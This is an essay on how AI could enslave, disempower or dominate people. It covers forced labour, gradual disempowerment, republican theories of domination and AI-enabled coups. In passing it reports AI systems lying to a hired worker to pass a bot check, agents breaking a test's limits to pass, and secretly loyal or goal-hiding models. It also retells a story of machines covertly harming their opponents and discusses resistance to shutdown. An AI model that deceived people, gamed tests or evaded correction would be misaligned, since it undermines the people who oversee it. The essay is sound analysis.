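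A person can have a comparative advantage in cleaning and still not earn enough to live on. If anyone can rent another robot that cleans ten rooms an hour for $1 an hour, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents a room. A person who cleans two rooms an hour can then earn at most 20 cents an hour, or $1.60 for an eight-hour day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day.

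Slavery would not pay at these prices. A master who took everything the cleaner produced would get $1.60 of work a day but spend perhaps $3 on food and shelter, losing money even without paying a guard. Cheap robots are therefore more likely to leave people without a living than enslaved. If robots were scarce and cost $100 an hour, as Smith's argument requires, the cleaner could earn up to $160 a day. That is a comfortable wage in most of the world, but it would also leave a master more than $150 a day in profit after food and shelter.

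Being replaced by machines has turned out well for some and badly for others. Two hundred years ago most Americans were farmers, and machines have since taken over almost all their work without causing mass unemployment, as the computer scientist Pedro Domingos notes in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Serve Humans, Not Enslave Them*. Horses did much worse, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million in the early twentieth century to about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

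Unlike horses, people can protect themselves by learning other trades, owning property and voting. Income from land or shares could support someone whose labour was worth nothing. But these protections depend partly on the bargaining power people get from being needed, and they might lose that power even if no machine enslaved them.

### While AI still needs human hands

The case for enslavement is strongest during the period Coulson describes, when AI is powerful but cannot yet maintain itself. Bales calls this the Goldilocks zone, and the RAND study of extinction also points to AI's dependence on humans for maintenance.

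Forced labour might be able to keep something as complicated as a data centre going, since it has been used in advanced industry before. Nazi Germany had about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war in its economy in August 1944, most of them there by force, and concentration camp prisoners assembled its V-2 rockets. In the Soviet Union, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev developed a successful bomber while he was a prisoner. Skilled work is still harder to coerce, because frightened workers can be careless and resentful ones can break things.

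Both of those states had many willing helpers, including guards, foremen and informers. An AI without enough robots to service its power stations would be unlikely to have enough to guard the technicians who did that work. It would have to recruit human guards by paying, persuading or deceiving them, and in most cases it could use the same methods on the technicians.

One test provides a little evidence about how an AI would choose to get human labour. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, outside researchers tested whether the model could get human help. With some assistance from the researchers, it asked a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it claimed to have poor eyesight. Payment and a lie were enough to get the worker's help, though the model had no means of using force.

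Payment might stop working if people understood what they were building. Technicians who knew that an AI intended to discard them once its robots were ready would have good reason to refuse any wage, and the AI would then need force or better lies. Stock's imaginary AI avoids this problem by not telling people what it is doing. But the technicians would have the most bargaining power at that point, because the AI would fail without them. It also could not rely on a few captive engineers, because a modern chip factory needs specialised machines and chemicals from several countries, and the people who make those need food, transport and electricity. The AI would have to control much of the world economy at once, and the easiest way to keep that economy running would probably be to leave most people in their paid jobs.

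Forced labour of this kind would probably be temporary, but people might not be freed when it ended. Stock imagines an AI that lets people serve it for a century while it trains robots to do everything they do, and then switches itself off without warning. He thinks 95 per cent of people would die within months because they had forgotten how to live without technology, and that the AI could later restart and hunt down the rest. Five per cent of today's population is about 415 million people, so hunting them down would be a very large task, and the scenario depends on hardly anyone still farming by hand. Still, an AI might have no reason to keep its servants once it stopped needing them.

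### Machines with no will of their own

Domingos argued in Scientific American in 2018 that AI systems are very unlikely to enslave or exterminate people because they have no will of their own. People give them goals, he argued, and the systems have freedom only in how they reach them. People can also check that the systems obey their constraints. He wrote that an AI is no more likely to turn against its makers than a person's hand is to slap them. The second scholar in *Erewhon* thought of machines similarly.

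The events of 2026 count against the part of Domingos's objection about checking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a test that people had given them, and they broke its limits to pass. They needed no will of their own to do this, and a system might likewise use forced labour if captives were useful for its task. Still, the objection is stronger against enslavement than against extinction. A machine could kill people as a side effect of something else, but to enslave them it would have to feed them, watch them, give them work and punish them day after day, and people would have many chances to notice and object.

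A drive to survive or dominate might also develop without anyone designing it. Ellis Cashmore suggests in Fair Observer that if different versions of an AI competed for computing power, and people or programs copied the effective ones more often, versions good at surviving would become common. He adds that nothing like this is happening now and that it probably never will. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, by contrast, expects natural selection to give AI systems instincts for self-preservation and dominance.

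In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply to Hendrycks that developers currently choose which AI systems survive, much as breeders choose which animals to breed, and can select for obedience. They think AI would become dangerous in the way Hendrycks fears if it went feral, with systems reproducing and competing without human supervision. If they are right, people are now domesticating AI, which is the reverse of what Coulson fears. But developers do not always select the traits they want. OpenAI found that its training had rewarded some of the cheating it was supposed to discourage.

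### Software that gives orders

Domingos worries more that the people who control AI will misuse it. Some evidence comes from workplaces where software already directs workers. In 2019 the news site *The Verge* published documents about an Amazon warehouse in Baltimore, where a system tracked each worker's speed and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said managers could override it. Delivery and taxi companies use similar software to assign jobs, set pay and suspend drivers.

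The writer Cory Doctorow calls a worker in this position a reverse centaur. In discussions of automation, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine. In a reverse centaur, the machine directs and the person does the labour. Doctorow's 2026 book on the subject is partly an argument about ownership. Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026) draws on the book to call for a future in which humans decide what happens to AI, instead of AI systems and the businessmen behind them deciding what happens to humans.

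A warehouse worker who takes instructions from a program is not a slave if she is free to leave, though she may feel she has little choice if every other employer nearby uses the same kind of program. The program is not her master either, because the company chose its targets, keeps the profit and can switch it off. Beth Singler, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Zurich, told Inverse that people often treat AI as though it were a new person when they need to recognise the humans behind it. She also thinks people's habit of trusting AI too much might drain humanity more than machines using humans as batteries, as they do in *The Matrix*.

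Courts and lawmakers have mostly held the company responsible. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam ruled for several drivers whom Uber had dismissed for suspected fraud. European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, and the court found that human involvement in some of the dismissals was little more than symbolic. A newer European Union directive on work for online platforms, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. It also bars platforms from using software to analyse workers' emotions or private conversations. In California, warehouse employers must tell workers their quotas and may not set quotas that prevent them from taking breaks or using the toilet.

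These rules all assume that a person or company is responsible for the software and can obey an order to change it. A machine would literally be a master if it set its own targets, used the results for its own purposes, and could not be overruled by any employer. No workplace system comes close to that. The computer scientist Matt Jones asks in *Forging Better Futures* (2026) whether the story of AI as an overlord has become so dramatic that people overlook the quieter ways AI is already changing them.

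People using AI to enslave other people are a much nearer danger than machines doing so themselves. The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal gangs were holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar, and about 100,000 in Cambodia, in compounds and forcing them to run online scams. Face recognition and automated monitoring could make such compounds cheaper to guard. But language models can also write the scam messages, so gangs that used them would need fewer captives. Changes in the compounds over the next few years will be some of the first real evidence of whether cheap AI reduces forced labour or makes it easier to impose.

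## Losing control step by step, without a conquest

People could lose control of their future even if no machine plotted against them and nobody enslaved them or seized power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they cannot work without human participation. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and religions need people to pass them on. If AI could fill all these roles, institutions would have less reason to look after people, and people would have less power to insist on it.

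People influence institutions on purpose when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also influence them without trying. For example, a government that wants more revenue builds schools because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. Kulveit and colleagues think that this unintended influence may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

### Workers, audiences and soldiers

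In the United States, about 60 per cent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. People therefore do most of the work and decide most of what the economy produces. A customer can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and she can pay for it because she earns wages too. If AI did the work, she could lose both her income and her say over what companies make.

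Competition would push companies to let AI make decisions as well as do tasks, since a firm whose managers checked every AI decision would be slower than its rivals. People would also stop preparing for jobs they expected AI to take. A student who thinks accountants will soon be obsolete has less reason to train as one, and the resulting shortage would give companies another reason to use AI. Workers could be at risk even while their wages were rising. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages grow early in automation and then collapse before machines can do every task.

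In their argument about culture, ideas and customs spread when people copy them. Both harmful and useful ideas can spread, but an idea that destroys its followers usually disappears with them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbids sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and now have only a handful. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, a destructive creed might survive without living believers.

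Something slightly like this has already happened. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, and this text ended up in the training data for later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, could slip into the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the personality lasted partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

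Governments depend on people for force as well as money. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed. With automated weapons and surveillance, a ruler would have less reason to worry about such refusals, or about protests. Governments also depend on people to write and interpret laws. If AI did this work, laws might become too complicated for people to follow without more help from AI.

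### A budget that no longer depends on wages

An invented example shows how a government's reasons to care about its citizens could change. Suppose a country's economy produces $100 billion a year, of which $60 billion goes to wages and $40 billion to profits, and the government taxes both at 30 per cent. AI then doubles the economy, but wages fall to $20 billion while profits rise to $180 billion.

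| $ billion a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Total tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Share of revenue that comes from wages | 60% | 10% |
| Extra revenue if better schools raise wages by a tenth | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Extra revenue if new power stations raise profits by a twentieth | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 2.5 | 0.5 |

If the schools and the power stations each cost $1 billion a year, a government that cared only about money would build the schools before the change and the power stations after it. The strike at first stops all production and costs the government a twelfth of its revenue. After the change, the AI systems keep working during the strike, so the government loses less than 1 per cent.

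The government in this example is twice as rich as before, so it could afford the schools. It no longer has its financial reason to build them, but it might still do so because it needs votes, fears a revolt or cares about children. It could also pay citizens $40 billion a year to replace their lost wages, but they would then depend on the government for most of their income, whereas it used to depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the economic fix relies more heavily on the state continuing to act in people's interests.

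Many governments might not get the new revenue. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable* (2025) points out that a country with its own AI laboratories or data centres can tax AI profits more easily than one that imports AI services, and that companies can move profits abroad. A country that lost its wage taxes and gained no AI revenue would have little money to help its people, even though it would have good reasons to.

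### What happened in oil states

Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse*, the political scientist Michael Ross (2015) reports that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy between 1960 and 2008. He also cites a statistical review of 29 studies that found oil has a robust negative effect on democracy.

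Some researchers doubt that oil is the cause. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism*, followed individual countries over long periods and found no link between dependence on oil or minerals and weaker democracy. Andersen and Ross disputed a later version of this analysis, which went back to 1800. Ross thinks the effect appeared only after the 1970s, so a long-run average could hide it. During that decade, many governments took over oil industries from foreign companies and began to keep far more of the money. If that explains the timing, the danger comes from the government's independent income rather than oil itself, which makes the comparison with AI more relevant.

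Oil has not had a consistent effect on countries that were already democratic. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil, and it now saves the revenue in a public fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada stayed democratic through resource booms, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela.

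Autocracies have also differed in how much resource wealth they share. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which each earned a little over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers share more of the money when they face a credible threat of revolt.

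A government whose money comes from elsewhere can therefore neglect its people, but whether it does seems to depend largely on the institutions it has when the money arrives. That is fairly reassuring for established democracies, including the United States, where most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters. But AI might also remove the threat of revolt that seems to have helped people in Oman, because it could replace the soldiers and police that oil could only pay for.

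### Why obedient AI would not be enough

Much safety research tries to make each AI system do what its developer or user wants. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because people as a whole could lose influence even if every system obeyed. A manager's AI might correctly tell her that replacing her staff would save money, and a minister's AI might correctly tell him that automating the tax office would make it faster. Their competitors would get the same advice, and if everyone followed it, nobody would gain an advantage over the others.

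Losing influence over one institution would make it harder to regain influence over the others, because institutions affect one another. Voters might make governments restrain companies, but companies can also sway voters and governments. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to influence both lawmakers and public opinion. AI companies could do the same, and a government that relied on their taxes would hesitate to restrain them. People who got most of their news and companionship from AI might also see less reason to object.

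Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote a detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. In the discussion that followed, he asked why the economy, culture and the state would not keep each other healthy, since they are fairly healthy now. This is a good question, because mutual reinforcement can strengthen a trend in either direction. Kulveit and colleagues rely on competition to explain why the trend would be away from human control. They expect any company or country that insists on human decisions to fall behind those that don't. Their paper does not measure how strong this pressure is, though it suggests things to track, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes.

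One of the paper's co-authors added that a government's AI would probably serve the state as an institution rather than its official leaders. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although he has no say in how it is spent. A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since one was executed and another deposed. The history of the monarchy therefore looks more like a violent takeover, at least until its later stages, when monarchs gave up their remaining powers peacefully.

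### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more extreme outcome. In relative disempowerment, people might be richer than today but decide very little. The paper compares this to the situation of many Indigenous peoples of North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence over the states they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet their basic needs. AI-run businesses would outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers would stop making things that only poor humans wanted. A government that no longer needed people might not step in.

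Inequality alone would not kill everyone. Keeping all 8.3 billion people at the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day would cost about $9 trillion a year, or 4 to 5 per cent of world output at comparable prices. If AI made the economy ten times larger and prices stayed the same, that share would fall below half a per cent. If scarce land and energy then made survival ten times as expensive, the share would only return to 4 to 5 per cent. Humanity could survive on a very small share of the world's income if people kept that share and divided it fairly evenly.

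Humanity would die out only if people everywhere lost almost all their property and public support, or if industry made the planet uninhabitable. Property might not be safe, because it depends on courts and police that people would no longer control. Subsistence farmers don't need to buy their food, but someone could take their land. Pollution seems a more plausible cause, since owning a house doesn't protect anyone from poisoned air or extreme heat. Andrew Critch, a researcher quoted by Kulveit and colleagues, fears that automated industries able to sustain themselves without humans would kill people through pollution, exhausted resources or war.

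The paper says only that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to extinction, and it explains this step in less detail than the loss of influence. Davidson tried to construct the strongest version of the argument. He found it harder to believe when it reached the point of everyone dying, because people would probably see that coming and try hard to prevent it.

### Owners, voters and honest advisers

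Davidson's main objection is that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition would push their pay down towards the cost of the computing power they run on, leaving them little to save. Governments could also tax what they earned. Davidson concludes that most people might lose power but a small group of owners and officials would keep it, which is a different danger from the one in the paper.

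Owning assets would give many people little protection. The poorer half of humanity owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. A reply to Davidson pointed out that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. People who lose their savings can recover if they can work, but those who live entirely on investments may not. Davidson answered that limits on who may invest mainly help rich people at the expense of everyone else. Such limits do not explain how machines would get ahead of the rich.

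Voting doesn't depend on having a job. Retired people usually pay less income tax than workers and do no military service, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. This counts against the idea that governments look after only the people they need. But pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and there has not yet been a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

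Davidson also expects that honest AI advisers could warn leaders before they lost control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so their leaders might be able to agree on a response, and a gradual process would give them time. His critics doubt that leaders would listen. Presidents and chief executives already choose bad advisers, and AI companies may find that flattery sells better than warnings. Some leaders might even knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards.

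They partly disagree about what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants, gradual disempowerment could happen even with aligned AI, because the developer might want it to flatter people. If an aligned AI must also protect its users' long-term interests and tell them the truth, disempowerment is much less likely, but companies might not choose to sell such an AI.

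Some evidence suggests that people like AI that undermines their judgement. *Who's in Charge* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with a greater risk of distortion. The study suggests that people working with AI will compete against people working alone before AI competes by itself. If the people using AI win while adopting its values, important work could drift away from what humans want. The study measured only individual conversations, so it cannot show whether this is happening to whole institutions.

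### If AI spreads like electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society as electricity and the internet did, and to remain under human control. They point out that inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt those products all take time. In fields where mistakes are dangerous, they expect adoption to lag decades behind what the technology can do. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around them.

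Narayanan and Kapoor also expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, such as deciding what it should do and checking the results. If they are right, companies and governments will still need people, and the main premise of gradual disempowerment will be false. The agents that broke into other companies' systems in 2026 gave employers a good reason to pay for this work.

The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but later stop resembling those of earlier inventions. Gradual disempowerment could also happen under slow adoption, since it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. Slow adoption would give people more time to respond, but also more time to get used to each loss.

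The prediction about control work is a more serious challenge to Kulveit and colleagues. They expect close supervision to become a handicap, because AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for people to check. People would then keep supervisory jobs only where the law required them, and the work might become a formality, as an Amsterdam court found human review to be in some of Uber's dismissals of drivers. Even useful supervision might not employ many people. If one person could oversee AI doing the work of a hundred, the other ninety-nine would have to find other work that employers needed.

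### Whether people would put up with it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. The scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that might slow or reverse the process. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, imagines similar conflict between people who live off AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it. He also expects different results in the United States, China and the European Union, which have very different institutions. He thinks fear of powerful AI could cause upheaval before such AI exists.

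Resistance seems likely, but it might not succeed. The Luddites failed to rid the mills of machines. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI, but they had bargaining power because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose that kind of power. If they are right, people have a better chance of winning protection now than they will later.

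Governments have begun to consider taxing AI as one form of protection. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the idea has moved from theory to concrete discussions among American lawmakers and industry leaders. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing the use of AI models, and argues that governments should act before they lose their incentive to help citizens. It overstates its comparison with oil states by claiming that most people in countries such as Oman live in abject poverty.

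Such taxes could still leave people dependent on whoever controls the budget. Davidson suggests that governments use the revenue to give everyone money to invest, but let them spend only the returns. People with their own investments would be harder to cut off than people waiting for a monthly payment, but they would still need courts willing to protect their property.

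## Rule by a kind machine, or by the people who own the machines

Suppose people lost control of their future to a superintelligence, but nobody was poor or forced to work, and the machine rarely told anyone what to do. Many people would still feel they had lost something. The republican tradition in political philosophy, which is unrelated to the US Republican Party, tries to explain what that loss is.

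### The slave with a gentle master

On one common view, you are free if nobody stops you from doing what you want. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin called this negative liberty. Oddly, it means that a slave counts as free if his master is kind or lazy enough to leave him alone. Republican philosophers think he is not free, because the master could change his mind at any time. *Digital Domination* (2025), which applies republican ideas to AI, calls living under such power domination.

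In *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), Robert Sparrow quotes a definition of domination from Philip Pettit, the best-known modern republican philosopher. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other could make. Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to respect the interests of the people affected, as those people see them.

Pettit has used the example of Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband indulges her in most things, but the law and custom of her day let him forbid almost anything, so she has to keep him in a good mood. By contrast, a government that has to answer to its citizens interferes with them when it collects taxes, but does not dominate them.

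Domination in this sense doesn't require forced labour. A machine with no use for human work could still dominate everyone.

### Sparrow's argument

In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, as saying that if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Most people who worry about this ask how to make computers friendly, which is part of what researchers now call alignment. Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues that friendliness would not be enough.

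Like many writers on superintelligence, he assumes that such a machine could defeat any human attempt to limit its power. If so, people would be safe from it only because it didn't want to harm them. They would live at its mercy however well it treated them, so it would dominate them.

Sparrow argues that even if a friendly AI interfered only for people's own good, it would be doing what a benevolent dictator does. Republicans hold that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that rulers must justify what they do and will lose power if they fail to convince people. The final check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it, but nobody could overthrow a superintelligence.

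Another answer is that the AI could carry out human decisions, as a civil service does, instead of making its own. Sparrow grants that AI can be a useful tool in this way, but a superintelligence would obey only as long as it wanted to.

The hardest case for Sparrow is an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He admits that this case pushes republican ideas to their limits, but he still thinks the AI would dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, people would be free only if the AI could not act against them, perhaps because its design made it incapable of wanting to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He also warns that a machine with a permanently fixed idea of human interests might come to disagree with people about what those interests were.

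Pettit suggests a practical test for domination: whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence and to try to please it, much as cats and dogs please their owners. He concludes that work on friendly AI is a distraction, and that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to build it.

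Calling alignment a "distraction" seems too strong. An unfriendly superintelligence might kill everyone, and alignment would prevent that. Even if it left people dominated, like well-kept pets, they would be better off than dead.

There is also a problem with saying that a machine dominates people because it could harm them if it wanted to. A democracy's army could seize power if all its soldiers wanted to, but few people would call Swedes the slaves of the Swedish army. The difference is probably that the soldiers would have to agree to do it. An officer who plans a coup risks others refusing to join and a court punishing him if it fails. Neither a single superintelligence nor a million copies of it with the same goals would face these risks. Sparrow's argument is therefore weaker if there are many AI systems with different makers and goals, each able to stop the others.

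### Laws and off switches

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether the law could restrain a superintelligence with a limited job, as it restrains a central bank. Legislators can give the bank an inflation target, question its governor in public, and replace the governor or change the bank's powers. These checks work because legislators can judge, with some help, whether the bank is doing well. If only the AI understood whether its policies were working, all of them would fail. A legal right to overrule the AI would be of little use if nobody could tell when to use it or make the AI comply.

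Rost also expects the limits on the AI's job to weaken over time. A legislature that saw the AI succeed at one task would have good reason to give it another, and in an emergency people might welcome its help with things it had no authority to do.

Rost asks why a superintelligence would let people switch it off. It might want to accept correction, but nobody knows how to guarantee that. Its design might make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to build such a capable system that way. It might be unable to escape, but then it would be less capable than Rost's question assumes. Rost adds that it might decide for itself that accepting correction was wise, though presumably it could also change its mind.

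One objection is that these tests come from democratic theory, so an AI that people cannot understand was bound to fail them. Rost answers that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, which suggests they are not rigged. This is a fair defence, but the conclusion still depends heavily on how far beyond human understanding the AI is assumed to be.

People can cut off the electricity to a machine they don't understand, even if it is much cleverer than they are. But if they came to depend on an AI, they could lose this advantage even before it could run its own power stations. If one system ran the hospitals, food deliveries and electricity grid, switching it off could kill thousands of people, and a government might tolerate a great deal before doing so. For the off switch to be useful, people would need another way to run those services.

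### Power without a will

Pettit defines domination in terms of an agent who decides whether to interfere. An earthquake can kill people but cannot dominate them, because it doesn't choose what to do. If AI systems have no will of their own, as Domingos argues, they might seem unable to dominate anyone.

But Pettit's definition doesn't appear to require consciousness. A company can dominate its workers even though it has no feelings. An AI agent that chooses between actions according to a goal probably has enough of a will to meet the definition.

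*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination differently, as reducing someone to an instrument for your own ends, without regard for them as a person with a life of their own. By that standard, a superintelligence that truly cared about people would not dominate them, however powerful it was. Pettit's account seems better here, because affection does not limit a master's power. Masters who were fond of their slaves could still sell them when they needed money.

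If an AI really had no goals of its own, its power would belong to whoever gave it orders. People would still have a master, but it would be that person or group rather than the AI.

### Asimov's Machines

Isaac Asimov imagined a ruler much like Sparrow's in his 1950 short story "The Evitable Conflict". The story is set in 2052, when supercomputers called Machines manage the world's economy so well that people have what they need and war is no longer necessary. Stephen Byerley, the elected World Co-ordinator, learns that the Machines have begun to make small errors that have hurt members of the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. Byerley suspects the Society of sabotage and wants to suppress it.

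Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, tells him that the errors are deliberate. The Machines must not allow humanity to come to harm, and they have concluded that humanity needs them. They therefore do a little harm to people who might remove them, and hide what they are doing so that nobody resists.

The Machines are gentler than Byerley, who wanted to suppress the whole movement. But from a republican point of view, they have damaged the most important check on their power, which is people's ability to challenge it. People cannot easily challenge a decision they believe was a mistake.

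Calvin argues that humanity never controlled its future, because economic and environmental forces always shaped it. This is partly true, but a drought does not single out people who oppose it, as the Machines do. Her stronger argument is that the Machines have made people safe.

### Trading freedom for safety

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) illustrates how valuable safety might be. If humanity survived for another million years, with 8 billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, 100 trillion people would live. A one in a million risk of extinction would then mean an average loss of 100 million lives. By this reasoning, even a slight reduction in risk could seem worth almost any loss of freedom. However, if the loss of freedom were permanent, nearly all of those people would live without it, which would also be an enormous harm.

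A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let *p* be the chance of extinction without a ruler, *v* the value of life under a kind ruler compared with a free life, and *q* the chance that the ruler turns out so cruel that life is worth nothing. If the ruler removes every risk of extinction, the trade is worthwhile only if

*v*(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*.

Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent and life under a kind ruler is worth 95 per cent of a free life. A 6 per cent chance that the ruler is cruel would then make accepting it worse than staying free, because 0.95 × 0.94 is about 0.89, and staying free is worth 0.90. If the risk of extinction were 50 per cent, accepting the ruler would look very good. These numbers are invented, but they show why a kind ruler might be worth accepting in a desperate situation and not otherwise. Sparrow also allows that people should perhaps agree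 to become an AI's pets in some circumstances.

The calculation leaves out whether people could change their minds. A ruler who was certain to leave would be much easier to justify, just as parents have great power over young children but lose it as the children grow up.

A world government might provide some of the same safety without a superintelligence. *Singleton* suggests that such a government could make nuclear war less likely and plan for pandemics globally, but warns that a tyrannical one with mass surveillance would itself be an existential risk. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday could become the excuse for creating that kind of tyranny. He suggested on Econlib (2008) that uniting the world against doomsday threats might be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

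### Rulers who need nobody

Human rulers have always needed other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will carry out orders and workers who will keep the economy running. The economist Ludwig von Mises went too far when he argued that even an autocrat must give the public what it wants (quoted in Caplan 2008), since many dictators have stayed in power while people hated them.

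Securing the army's obedience can be the hardest part of taking or keeping power. In 1989 Deng Xiaoping had to overcome divisions in the Chinese military before it crushed the protests in Beijing, and The New York Review of Books judged two years later that he had had barely enough authority. The leaders of the failed Moscow coup in 1991 did not have enough authority.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could free a ruler from this problem. They have in mind systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and that can operate robots as capable as soldiers. These would be far more advanced than the AI of 2025. They describe several ways in which such systems could help someone seize power:

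- **Open loyalty.** A president might insist, as head of the armed forces, that military robots follow his orders. If their makers also told them to obey the law, but never settled which came first, the robots might obey an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI researchers to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could do the same to the generation after, until the army bought some of them. Researchers have already built simple models that hide a goal until they can act on it.
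- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself, then use it to hack the army's robots or build a robot army of its own.

People plotting a coup would not need to control the whole army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because other forces did not intervene. Mature democracies rarely have coups, partly because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be loyal. Robot soldiers would not have this loyalty unless someone designed them to.

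After a coup, machines could keep the economy going through a general strike. They could also replace the ruler's supporters, so nobody would be left to desert him. He might govern kindly, but by Pettit's definition he would still dominate everyone else.

The plan is also dangerous for the ruler. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that he would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, without being able to rely on people to control them. If the systems were only pretending to be loyal, they could take power for themselves.

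### Why such rule might last

In *The totalitarian threat*, a 2008 book chapter, Caplan asks why past tyrannies ended. He writes that brutal governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. They wanted to turn ordinary people into willing servants. The Nazis fell after less than thirteen years because they lost a war. The Soviet Union and China became less murderous after Stalin and Mao died.

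Caplan thinks this was largely luck. In his view, later Soviet leaders were not ruthless enough, and he claims on Econlib (2010) that Stalin could have kept the system going in the 1980s by killing a few million people. A totalitarian state can try to protect future leaders from foreign ideas, but then it risks falling behind its rivals. Caplan therefore most fears technology that solves the problem of succession, and movement towards a world government, which would have no rivals (Econlib (2005)).

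AI might solve the problem of succession for dictators. A dictator could leave behind machines that enforced his wishes after he died, without ever relaxing them. This would work only if the machines kept to those wishes for centuries, so he would first have to solve the alignment problem.

Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. If the risk were steady, that would be about half a per cent each century. He called the estimate a guess and made it long before today's AI existed. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* rates this outcome as less likely than some other global catastrophes, but with great uncertainty.

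### Rivals, rules and failed predictions

Other countries might prevent a lasting tyranny, as the Allies did in Germany. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that very fast progress in AI could let one country dominate all the others. That country would need a large lead that its rivals could not close by copying, spying or threatening war.

Rivals do not always bring down a tyranny either. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, longer than the Soviet Union existed. Its regime has survived two successions, a terrible famine and the example of a much richer South Korea. North Korea is a problem for the claim in *Stable totalitarianism* that every totalitarian regime has eventually fallen to outside forces, internal resistance or changing values.

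Competition between countries also has dangers. Guive Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that it could produce a future almost nobody would have chosen. A world government could prevent this, as could strong cooperation between countries or a strong advantage for defence over attack. But a world government might also make a permanent dictatorship easier to impose.

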